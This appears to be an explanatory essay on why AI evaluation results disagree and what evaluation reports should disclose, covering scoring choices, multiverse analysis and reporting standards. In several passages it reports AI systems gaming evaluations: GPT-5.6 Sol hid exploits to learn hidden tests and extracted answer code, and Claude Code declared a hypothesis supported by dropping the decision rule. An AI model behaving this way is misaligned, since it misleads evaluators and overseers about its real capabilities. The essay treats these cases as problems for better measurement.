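Once both teams can reproduce both results from the same records, the disagreement must come from differences between their analyses. They can start from one team's analysis, adopt the other's choices one by one, and record the estimate after each change. If they recorded only the verdict, they would miss a choice that moves the estimate most of the way to the threshold.

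AI evaluations contain choices that few people would think to check. Many evaluators use an AI judge, a language model that grades other models' answers. In November 2026, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, tested how much the grades depend on the numerical scale. They kept the answers and the grading criteria the same and changed only the range of numbers that the judge could use, then converted every grade to a scale from 0 to 100. These are some of the averages for Arena-Hard, a set of difficult open-ended requests:

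| Scale given to the judge | Average grade after conversion |
|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 97.4 |
| 0 to 10 | 93.3 |
| 0 to 100 | 93.3 |
| 0.74 to 1.48 | 89.9 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 88.3 |

The first three scales are ordinary, although nobody is likely to use the last two. If the pass mark were 95, the same answers would pass on a scale of 0 to 5 and fail on a scale of 0 to 10. Across six benchmarks, 14.2% of individual grades differed by more than ten points from the grade on the 0-to-5 scale. Grades were more sensitive to the scale on tasks that call for judgment, such as writing (19.9%), than on tasks with checkable answers (11.8%). The judge in these tests was GPT-5-mini, and stronger judges were generally less sensitive.

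Some of the effect may come from chance or from other differences between tests. With the scale from 0.74 to 1.48, 28.8% of the Arena-Hard grades moved by more than ten points in the main comparison, but only 13.8% did in a follow-up. Before attributing the disagreement to a choice, the teams should repeat the original analysis unchanged to see how much the result varies on its own.

National AI institutes did something similar in a joint exercise published in January 2026 (Vij, Chua and colleagues, *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*). Nine institutes and government offices tested the safeguards of two open-weight models in ten languages. Singapore's institute ran the tests in every language. Japan and Australia then reran the Japanese and Mandarin tests with the same settings but slightly different computing environments, to check whether the environment affected the results. The institutes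 also ran the English tests three times and the Japanese tests twice, and considered the results consistent enough to use a single run for each language. An AI judge graded the answers, and human annotators checked its grades and overrode those they disagreed with.

The comparison between languages is harder to interpret. Safety results in every language were within about 10% to 15% of the English ones, but the translation, the cultural references and the annotators all changed along with the language. A lower score in Malay could reflect weaker safeguards, an awkward translation or a stricter annotator. If the same bilingual people graded a sample of answers in both languages, the institutes could see how much of the difference came from the annotators.

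### Two changes that matter only together

Changing one choice at a time can miss the cause of a disagreement. Suppose a model must score 50% to pass. Team A gives it 100 tasks and counts cheating as failure. Team B uses the same 100 tasks plus 100 more and counts cheating as success. On the original tasks, the model succeeds 44 times without cheating and cheats four times. On the added tasks, it succeeds 46 times without cheating and cheats 26 times.

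| | Cheating counts as failure | Cheating counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Original 100 tasks | 44% (Team A) | 48% |
| All 200 tasks | 45% | 60% (Team B) |

Changing only the scoring rule in Team A's analysis adds four points, and changing only the task set adds one. Neither change alone gets the model to 50%, but together they add 16 points and the model passes. The choices interact because most of the cheating happens on the added tasks, so the scoring rule matters much more there.

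If we start from Team B's analysis, reversing either choice makes the model fail. If each team reversed one choice at a time from its own analysis, Team A would conclude that neither choice matters, while Team B would conclude that each one is decisive. The teams therefore need to test all four combinations of the two choices.

No single choice is responsible for the 16 points. If the teams want to divide the points between the two choices anyway, they can average over the two possible orders. The scoring rule adds 4 points if they change it first and 15 if they change it second, an average of 9.5. The task set adds 1 point if they change it first and 12 if they change it second, an average of 6.5.

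Choices combine in this way in real research too. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, had AI agents produce thousands of analyses of the immigration question and kept the 4,392 that passed an AI review. Analyses based on the number of immigrants already in a country were much more likely to find that immigration reduces support for social policies, while those based on new arrivals tended towards the opposite conclusion. No single choice fully determined the direction of the result, but a statistical model that used all the choices together predicted it well. Given one analysis with a positive result and one with a negative result, the model would rank them correctly 92% of the time. That figure may be too high, because each agent produced about 100 analyses and many of them were probably similar.

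### Running every combination

A multiverse analysis runs every defensible combination of choices on one dataset and reports all the results. Ten choices with two options each, for example, give 1,024 combinations. The teams can then see what share of the analyses supports each verdict and which choices change the result most.

The main weakness is that indefensible combinations can outnumber the good ones. As *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* points out, the method assumes that every combination is correct. Suppose there are six choices with three options each, and one option for each choice is a mistake. Only 64 of the 729 combinations contain no mistake. If 90% of the analyses found no effect, the mistakes might be the only reason.

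Gao and Xiao screen the options before anyone has seen a result. In their system, one AI agent lists the options, and another grades them as valid, questionable or invalid and decides in advance how to test for statistical significance. Across ten published management studies, the second agent rated 281 of 1,857 options invalid, or about 15%. At that rate, without screening, a random combination of six options would include an invalid one about 63% of the time.

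In one of the ten studies, 95% of the screened analyses agreed with the published direction of the effect, but only 17% were also statistically significant. In another, the published conclusion held in 58% of the analyses that used the original definition of the outcome and in 2% of those that used an alternative. Readers of that study know they have to decide how the outcome should be defined, which is more useful than knowing only an overall percentage.

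Screening shifts part of the disagreement to which options are valid. In three of the ten studies, the AI agent rated the researchers' own main choice invalid, and those researchers might well object. Two rival teams could grade the options separately, run the combinations that both accept, and then add the disputed options one at a time.

The list can also leave out good options. Gao and Xiao's 150 agents all fitted a trend line when they measured changes in the stock market. In an earlier study with similar questions, 58% of human teams had calculated relative changes instead. The instructions may have steered the agents towards a trend, but a multiverse built only from the agents' ideas would have omitted the most common human method.

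Miao and colleagues use a multiverse to judge how unusual a single published result is. Their m-value is twice the share of analyses with results at least as extreme as the published one, counting only those on the same side of the distribution. If published analyses were typical of the 4,392 analyses in the multiverse, about 5% of them would have an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% of the human teams' estimates of the effect of immigration did. A low m-value is a good reason to ask why a team chose its analysis, but it does not show that the analysis is wrong, because the correct analysis will look extreme if most analysts make the same mistake.

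### What happens when many analysts share one dataset

Many-analyst studies show how much defensible analyses differ in practice. In a 2020 brain-imaging study, 70 teams received the same scans of 108 people and answered nine yes-or-no questions about whether a particular brain region was active. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* reports that no two teams prepared the images the same way, and that the differences affected their conclusions.

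Breznau and colleagues tried to identify the choices that caused such differences. Their teams submitted 1,261 statistical models, of which 1,253 produced estimates. Slightly more than half of the estimates showed no significant effect of immigration, a quarter showed the predicted fall in support for social policies, and 17% showed a rise. Some teams drew two conclusions, one for each measure of immigration. The teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of the 89 conclusions, supported it in 23, and judged in 12 that the data could not test it. The organisers recorded 107 common choices, but these explained only 2.6% of the variation in the estimates. The teams' expertise and prior beliefs explained little more.

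Engzell (2023) objects in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight* that the teams tested several hypotheses, since the data contained six measures of support for social policy and at least two of immigration. Breznau and Rinke (2023) answer in *Reply to Engzell* that they wanted to reproduce a common situation, in which researchers have a hypothesis and some data that seem suitable for testing it. Both points are reasonable, and Engzell's is another reason to agree on one quantity first.

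Tracing a disagreement is still possible despite the 2.6% figure. Breznau and colleagues looked for choices that had a similar effect across all the teams, and they could include only a few interactions. Two teams with the same data and working code have a much easier task, because a finite list of differences between their programs must account for the whole gap between their results.

More data or more skilled analysts may not bring agreement. In the reanalyses of 100 published claims, Aczel and colleagues found that neither higher self-rated expertise nor a larger sample made analysts more likely to match the original estimate. However, reanalyses of experiments reached the original conclusion more often than reanalyses of observational data, by 13 percentage points.

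Researchers have recently begun to use AI agents as analysts, which lets them change one thing about the analyst and keep everything else the same. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran 4,946 analyses of three datasets, including METR's first trial of AI coding tools. Although they specified exactly which quantity to estimate, the 3,303 analyses that passed an AI audit often reached conflicting conclusions. Agents encouraged to search for support for the hypothesis found it more often than agents told that the hypothesis was implausible, by 34 percentage points on one dataset and 66 on METR's. Telling agents only that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible had a modest effect.

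Miao and colleagues found a stronger effect of belief alone. They told some agents that immigration weakens support for social policies and others that it increases support, and asked all of them to analyse the data rigorously. The average gap between the two groups' estimates was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views. Across four questions, including this one, 86% of the agents' reports passed an AI review, and most of a smaller sample passed a review by human experts. A reader of the finished reports would therefore have had little chance of finding the cause of the gap. When Alizadeh and colleagues gave agents an anti-immigration belief, the agents changed their methods, but their estimates did not shift overall.

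Differences in procedure may help explain why these three studies disagree about how much belief matters. Each of Miao and colleagues' agents ran 100 analyses in ten rounds and then chose one to report. The two groups' results were almost identical in the first round, diverged as the agents saw more results, and diverged further when the agents made their final choice. Alizadeh and colleagues compared all their agents' estimates, so selecting a single favourite could not have the same influence. The studies also used different AI models. Nobody has yet tested these differences one at a time.

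In Gao and Xiao's experiment, the spread of AI analysts' estimates barely changed when they reviewed one another's work in writing. Showing them the five top-rated reports narrowed it greatly for some measures, but mostly because they imitated those reports. On trading volume, 87% of the analysts that had counted dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. Rivals who want to learn from each other should therefore exchange data and code rather than just look for a conclusion both can accept.

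### Choosing a test that could settle the dispute

If nobody observed the cause, the teams need a new measurement for which their accounts predict different results, such as separate counts for pupils in the school example or new runs of GPT-5.6 Sol without the loopholes.

Some tasks would be much more informative than others. In the invented example with ten attempts at each task length, one account holds that the model would have failed every task on which it cheated. The other holds that it would have succeeded as often as it did in its honest runs. They make these predictions for new runs without loopholes:

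| Task length | Success rate if cheating hid failures | Success rate if cheating runs were typical | New runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 100% | 100% | No number is enough |
| 8 hours | 60% | 75% | About 140 |
| 16 hours | 30% | 60% | About 40 |

The teams could agree to run the model 40 times on 16-hour tasks, then accept the first account if it succeeds fewer than 18 times and the second otherwise. Whichever account is true, the chance of rejecting it by bad luck is then only 2% or 3%. The runs must cover many different tasks, because repeated attempts at one task usually have the same result.

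In an adversarial collaboration, rivals design a test together and agree in advance which results would count against each of them. They need to write down the number of runs, the scoring rule and the cut-off before they start. They should also agree on what to do if the model finds a new loophole, and on what range of results near the cut-off would leave the question open.

Having each side write its own plan is not enough. All the teams in the immigration study filed a plan before they ran their models, and their conclusions still split. A plan makes it harder for a team to pick whichever analysis gives the answer it wants, but two plans written separately may test different claims.

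The agreement must also cover how to get from the estimate to the verdict. When Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude Code to look for results that supported the hypothesis, the share of runs in which it declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%, although its estimates hardly changed. Claude Code did this mainly by leaving out the rule for reaching a conclusion. The agreement must also specify how close two estimates have to be to count as matching. Aczel and colleagues decided in advance that two estimates matched if they differed by no more than 0.05 on a standard scale of effect size, and 34% of the reanalyses matched the original. With a tolerance four times as wide, 57% did.

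Sometimes no result could change either side's mind, as in the disagreement over the weight CAISI gave to hacking tasks. The two sides can then stop looking for a decisive measurement and publish the verdict under each set of weights.

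## What should an evaluation report disclose?

Rival teams can exchange records and rerun each other's analyses, but most readers have only the published report. It should show which choices the verdict depends on and how close the results came to supporting the opposite verdict. We can work out what to include from cases where readers could not check a result, or where a detail that evaluators often omit turned out to matter.

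| What to disclose | Case that shows why | What a reader could then test |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version, provider and settings | Different companies may serve the same model with different capabilities | Whether two evaluators tested the same system |
| Scaffold and token budget | DeepSeek reported 80.6% for V4 Pro on SWE-bench Verified, and CAISI got 74% | Whether another set-up would close the gap |
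| Task list and how the evaluators chose it | Leaving out public tasks cut Opus 4.6's time horizon from 12 hours to about seven | Whether a few tasks decide the result |
| Result of every run on every task | A model's attempts at one task usually all succeed or all fail | Whether the margin of error is too narrow |
| Runs flagged, dropped or imputed (estimated from other results) | CAISI ran V4 Pro on an unstated number of hacking challenges and estimated the rest | How large the error in the estimate could be |
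| Scoring rule and its alternatives | GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was 11 hours or more than 270, depending on how METR scored cheating | Whether the verdict survives another rule |
| Weights and statistical model | Three benchmarks with half the weight put V4 Pro behind Opus 4.6 | Whether other weights would change the ranking |
| The line behind the verdict, and the estimate's distance from it | A significance threshold split the football teams 20 to nine | Whether two teams disagree about the evidence or only about the label |
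| Verdict under each defensible alternative | Corrected delays moved England's *R* below 1 before lockdown | Which choice reverses the verdict |
| Other evidence that decided the matter | METR set aside all three of Sol's horizons and used other evidence | Whether that evidence supports the verdict |

The results of individual runs can matter even when everyone agrees on the average. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) compares an AI agent that always fails the same tasks with one that fails unpredictably. Suppose both agents attempt each task five times and succeed in 70% of runs. The first succeeds all five times on 70% of the tasks. If the second has a 70% chance of success on every attempt, it succeeds all five times on only about 17% of them. A company could avoid giving the first agent the tasks it fails, but it could not predict when the second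 would fail.

### One page for readers, a file for re-analysts

An evaluation report needs two parts, because few readers want hundreds of transcripts but nobody can redo an analysis from a summary. The first part is a single page that states the conclusion and the analytical choices that could change it.

The second is a file for re-analysis. Its main part is a table with one row per run, listing the task's label, its length or difficulty, the score, the tokens used and any flag. The file also contains the tasks, the transcripts, the code and a record of the settings the evaluators tried and rejected. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends keeping most of this, including the logs of any AI judge. It also recommends labelling each run as debugging, development or final test. Without those labels, a re-analyst might count a trial run as a result.

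Here is the one-page part for Larch 3, an invented model:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question and line | Does Larch 3 succeed in at least 50% of runs on a set of AI research tasks? If so, the developer's policy requires tighter security. The developer set the line before testing. |
| Verdict | Below the line, but not securely |
| Estimate | 43%, with a 95% interval from 34% to 52%. This is 7 points, or 1.5 standard errors, below the line. |
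| Model and settings | Version of 2 March, on the developer's own service, with the highest reasoning setting and safeguards off |
| Scaffold and budget | Basic tool loop, version 2.1, with 2 million tokens per run. Doubling the budget on 20 practice tasks added 2 points. |
| Tasks | 80 tasks, which we drew at random from a private pool of 200 before testing |
| Runs | 400 runs, five per task: 168 successes, 180 failures, 42 with cheating (on 12 tasks) and 10 that server faults cut short. We dropped the last 10 and imputed no scores. |
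| Scoring rule | Hidden tests decide success. Cheating counts as failure. |
| Weights and statistical model | Every run counts equally. The interval comes from resampling whole tasks. |
| Verdict under alternatives | Discard cheating runs: 48%, below. Count cheating as success: 54%, above. Count the 10 lost runs as successes: 44.5%, below. |
| Other evidence | We closed the loopholes and repeated the 42 cheating runs. Nine succeeded. Using these results gives 45%, below. |
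| Independence | The developer paid for computing and had five days to check the draft for confidential details. It removed the name of one internal tool. |

The verdict changes under one scoring rule, but readers can see how much this matters. Larch 3 would need 195 successes in 390 runs to reach the threshold. It has 168 without cheating, so it would have needed 27 more legitimate successes from the 42 runs in which it cheated. When the evaluators closed the loopholes, it succeeded in only nine, so the scoring rule is a weak reason to doubt the verdict.

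The choice of tasks is a better reason. Even if the true success rate is 43%, a repeat with 80 different tasks would give a result of 50% or higher about 7% of the time. Readers can work this out only because the evaluators reported how many standard errors the result was from the 50% threshold.

Readers also need to know how the evaluators calculated the interval. Since attempts at the same task tend to give the same result, 390 runs on 80 tasks provide much less information than runs on 390 different tasks. Evaluators who treated every run as independent would have reported an interval from 38% to 48%, and the verdict would have looked secure.

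The evaluators decide which alternatives count as defensible, so they could leave out an inconvenient one. Publishing the table of runs limits this problem because anyone can then apply a rule the evaluators did not list.

### Two published reports

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) discloses much of what is on the list. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. CAISI judged it roughly as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was about six months older, and roughly as capable at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which was about four months older.

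CAISI describes its set-up in detail. It ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2 that stores each number in 8 bits instead of 16, because Z.ai appears to serve that version to its own users. To check that compression had not hurt performance much, it reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks. It names the scaffold, gives the token budgets and explains how it counts tokens. It also discloses that it tested the American models with some safeguards switched off, so the public might get worse results on hacking tasks.

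One of these details, the prompt, could reverse a comparison. CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests and reports that scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. GLM-5.2 averages 97.3% on the three tests, and DeepSeek V4 Pro averages 96.4%. V4 Pro's scores match those CAISI published in May, so CAISI apparently did not rerun V4 Pro with the new prompt. Without that prompt, GLM-5.2 would have scored lower than V4 Pro.

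CAISI also prints Z.ai's claim next to its own findings, so readers can see that the two used different tests. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding. CAISI found it well below even the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, its private programming test.

The report is weaker on how CAISI combined the results. In May, CAISI said it weighted five domains equally and promised a fuller account of its method. The July report does not give the weights or the results on individual tasks. It again marks V4 Pro's hacking score as imputed without giving the number of challenges the model attempted.

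CAISI also changed the tests between May and July and does not explain why. The July suite leaves out the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, which had counted heavily against V4 Pro, and adds a second hacking benchmark. This change may account for some of the difference between V4 Pro's lag of eight months and GLM-5.2's six. On the eight benchmarks used for both models, GLM-5.2 leads by only about two percentage points if the four remaining domains count equally. CAISI could show how much the change matters by recalculating V4 Pro's lag with the July suite.

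METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol is better at disclosing alternative analyses, since it gives the time horizon under three scoring rules. But it gives neither the number of cheating runs nor the tasks on which they occurred. With the results of individual runs, readers could estimate how many of the cheating runs would have had to succeed honestly for Sol to match Claude Mythos Preview. The post also omits the benchmark scores from OpenAI that helped METR reach its verdict, so readers cannot check that part of the evidence.

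### What current standards require

Several organisations have published guidance on reporting. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts and proposed a checklist, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, for AI developers' reports on chemical and biological risks. They were responding to reports that left out basic details. OpenAI, for example, had changed a public biology benchmark from multiple-choice to open-ended questions for its o3 model. That made the test harder and more realistic, but readers need to know about such a change before they compare scores.

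*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), applies to evaluations of every kind. The international network's guidance, completed in July 2026, covers tests that a computer can grade. None of the three is binding. The next table compares them with the list.

| Item | STREAM, version 1 | International Network | ISED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Yes | Yes | Yes |
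| Scaffold and token budget | Partly, under methods for drawing out the model's abilities | Partly, under settings | Partly, under settings |
| Task list and how chosen | Number, type and one example | Reasons for choosing each benchmark | Description, with many tasks held back |
| Result of every run | No, only summary figures and the number of runs | Evaluators keep the logs but need not publish them | No |
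| Runs flagged, dropped or imputed | No | Evaluators document problems and fixes | Not specifically |
| Scoring rule and alternatives | Rule, and results under other test conditions | Rule | Rule and the reasons for it |
| Weights and statistical model | No | Method of combining scores | Formula or code for the measure |
| Line and distance from it | Line only | No | No |
| Verdict under each alternative | Only notable disagreements | No | No |
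| Other deciding evidence | Partly | No | No |

The guidance is good on how evaluators ran a test but much weaker on how they reached a verdict. The international network's guidance doesn't cover the interpretation of results. STREAM goes furthest. It calls for reports to state which results would establish or rule out a dangerous ability, what would prove the conclusions wrong, and how long the developer allowed for interpreting the results before release. But a report could include all of this and still not show that another scoring rule would have reversed the verdict.

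NIST's guidance on automated benchmarks, AI 800-2, is also voluntary. NIST took comments on the first draft until 31 March 2026, and the international network was still citing that draft in July. According to Princeton University, the draft advises evaluators to document their settings, to consider publishing results for individual test items as well as averages, and to qualify their claims. It treats the release of transcripts as an emerging practice. Princeton's researchers want NIST to treat transcripts as essential for judging safety. In their study of a customer-service test, they found from transcripts that wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violation, which they could not have learned from the final scores.

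In a companion publication, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend a type of regression that can separate differences between questions from random variation between attempts. They argue that evaluators should state which statistical model they are using, and they demonstrate theirs on 22 language models and three benchmarks. Their approach would help with the Larch 3 interval, but not with deciding how to score cheating. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) introduces another draft, on measuring how much AI helps people carry out a task. Comments are open until 22 February 2027.

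The EvalEval coalition, a group of researchers who study AI evaluation, has developed a shared format for reporting results. This makes it easier to compare results from different sources, but evaluators still have to supply the missing details.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires more of the companies that sign it. As the international network notes, their evaluations must be reproducible and show both internal validity (the test was sound) and external validity (the results apply outside the test). A company could hardly make an evaluation reproducible without recording most of the first seven items on the list. However, signatories send their full reports to the EU's AI Office, and the public may see only a summary.

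California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, requires large AI developers to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model. The summaries must include the results and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Developers must also publish a framework that describes the thresholds they use. The law does not require them to publish individual runs, alternative scoring rules or the distance between a result and a threshold.

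The White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether it covers any of these gaps.

Epidemiologists have faced the same problem. In *Wrong but Useful*, Holmdahl and Buckee (2020) warned that published Covid-19 forecasts usually showed only one kind of uncertainty. An interval might, for instance, reflect random variation in an outbreak but not the possibility that the model described transmission wrongly. They suggested readers ask about a model's purpose, assumptions, uncertainty, data and setting.

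EPIFORGE, a 19-item guideline for reporting epidemic forecasts, gives authors instructions on similar questions. It covers the data, code, assumptions and uncertainty, and includes a comparison with another model where possible. That comparison mainly checks accuracy. Two equally accurate models can still support different advice about closing schools, so authors could follow EPIFORGE without revealing that their advice depends on which model they chose.

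### Published tasks can leak into training

If evaluators publish their tasks, developers may train on them, deliberately or by accident. ISED recommends holding back a large proportion of the tasks, because developers can also use published ones to generate similar training material. Evaluators can then compare scores on the hidden and published tasks to detect such training. In July 2026 NIST launched a programme that tests models only on data they have not seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

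This is a good reason to withhold the tasks, but not the scores. A table that lists five results for "task 37" reveals almost nothing that could help a model pass it. Readers could still refit a time-horizon curve under any of the three rules from the task lengths, scores and cheating flags.

Secrecy makes it harder to find bad tasks. Princeton's researchers found grading errors in the customer-service test that made AI agents look worse at predicting their own failures than they were. When the researchers used only verified tasks, the agents' predictions looked better in almost every case. A table of scores would not have exposed those errors. Evaluators can publish a few sample tasks immediately and the rest when they retire the test, perhaps because the best models solve nearly every task. The delayed release comes too late to affect the original decision, but it lets others check whether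 the test was sound before evaluators build the next one the same way.

### Transcripts may be dangerous or confidential

A transcript of a successful hacking run may contain a working attack, and one from a biology test may contain instructions for making something harmful. Others may reveal a developer's trade secrets. Evaluators can often remove the sensitive passages and leave the rest. A redacted log should still include the score, the tokens used, the reason for any flag and marks showing where evaluators removed text.

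Redaction works less well when the dangerous passage is also the evidence, because a reader may need to see exactly what a model did to judge whether it cheated. A short description can help. METR reports that Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests, and that in another task it extracted source code containing the expected answer. Most readers would call both cheating, and neither description would help anyone repeat them. But readers can't tell from these two examples whether the other flagged runs were equally clear cases of cheating.

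A trusted re-analyst could check those runs. McCaslin and colleagues propose that developers give sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that body in the report. ISED similarly distinguishes between what evaluators should tell the public, trusted institutions and the developer. The re-analyst could read a random sample instead of every run. If evaluators had mislabelled 10% of the runs, a sample of 30 would contain at least one mislabelled run about 96% of the time.

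The statement should specify what the re-analyst checked, for example "We rescored 30 random runs and disagreed about two." A statement such as "We reviewed the evaluation" is too vague, because it could mean that the re-analyst only read the summary.

Software may reduce how much evaluators have to hand over. NIST lists a research agreement between CAISI and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops tools for analysing private data without direct access to it. An outsider could use such a tool to recalculate a verdict from confidential scores, but somebody would still have to read a run to judge whether the model cheated. Under SB 53, developers may redact trade secrets and dangerous details from their own reports, but they must explain the redactions where they can and keep the original text for five years.

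### Developers may review the report

Outside evaluators often depend on developers for early access to a model, and in return developers want to protect their secrets. METR considers it reasonable for developers to check a report for confidential details. Its post on Sol opens with a note about OpenAI's review. METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that the review would cover confidentiality and not the conclusions about risk. METR was also free to publish anything that relied only on information that had become public.

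The note is a good example of what to disclose. Readers learn who reviewed the post, what OpenAI could block and whether the review changed any conclusion. But readers see such a note only if the developer lets evaluators publish the report. If developers blocked unfavourable reports and approved favourable ones, the public would get a misleading picture even if every published note were truthful.

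To prevent this, evaluators could announce each evaluation and its publication date before it starts, so that outsiders would notice a missing report. The contract could allow the developer to remove specific facts but not the verdict. If the verdict depended on a removed fact, the evaluator would say so in the report, and a trusted re-analyst could check it. Some developers might refuse these terms and give less access. An evaluator would then have to choose between a shallower test that the developer can't censor and a deeper one that it can partly censor, which is the option METR chose.

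### Full records cost money

Evaluators often work to a release date, and small organisations may struggle to prepare hundreds of transcripts for publication. The international network does not say which of its recommendations they should prioritise.

The one-page minimum adds little to the cost of an evaluation. Evaluators already know the model version, the budget and the number of runs they dropped. Standard evaluation software records each run automatically, and if evaluators have flagged the disputed runs, they can apply another scoring rule without new runs. Reading transcripts to find disputed runs, removing dangerous material and running extra tests are more expensive. McCaslin and colleagues provide a three-page template to save developers time.

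Evaluators with little money can spend it on disclosure where the verdict is most likely to change. ISED suggests matching the amount of disclosure to a system's risks, but the amount should also depend on how close the score is to the threshold. If a model scores 10% against a threshold of 50% and no defensible choice raises its score above 15%, releasing every transcript would probably not change anyone's mind. If it scores 48%, a few disputed runs could decide the verdict, so the evaluators should at least publish the score of every run and let somebody outside the organisation read the disputed ones.
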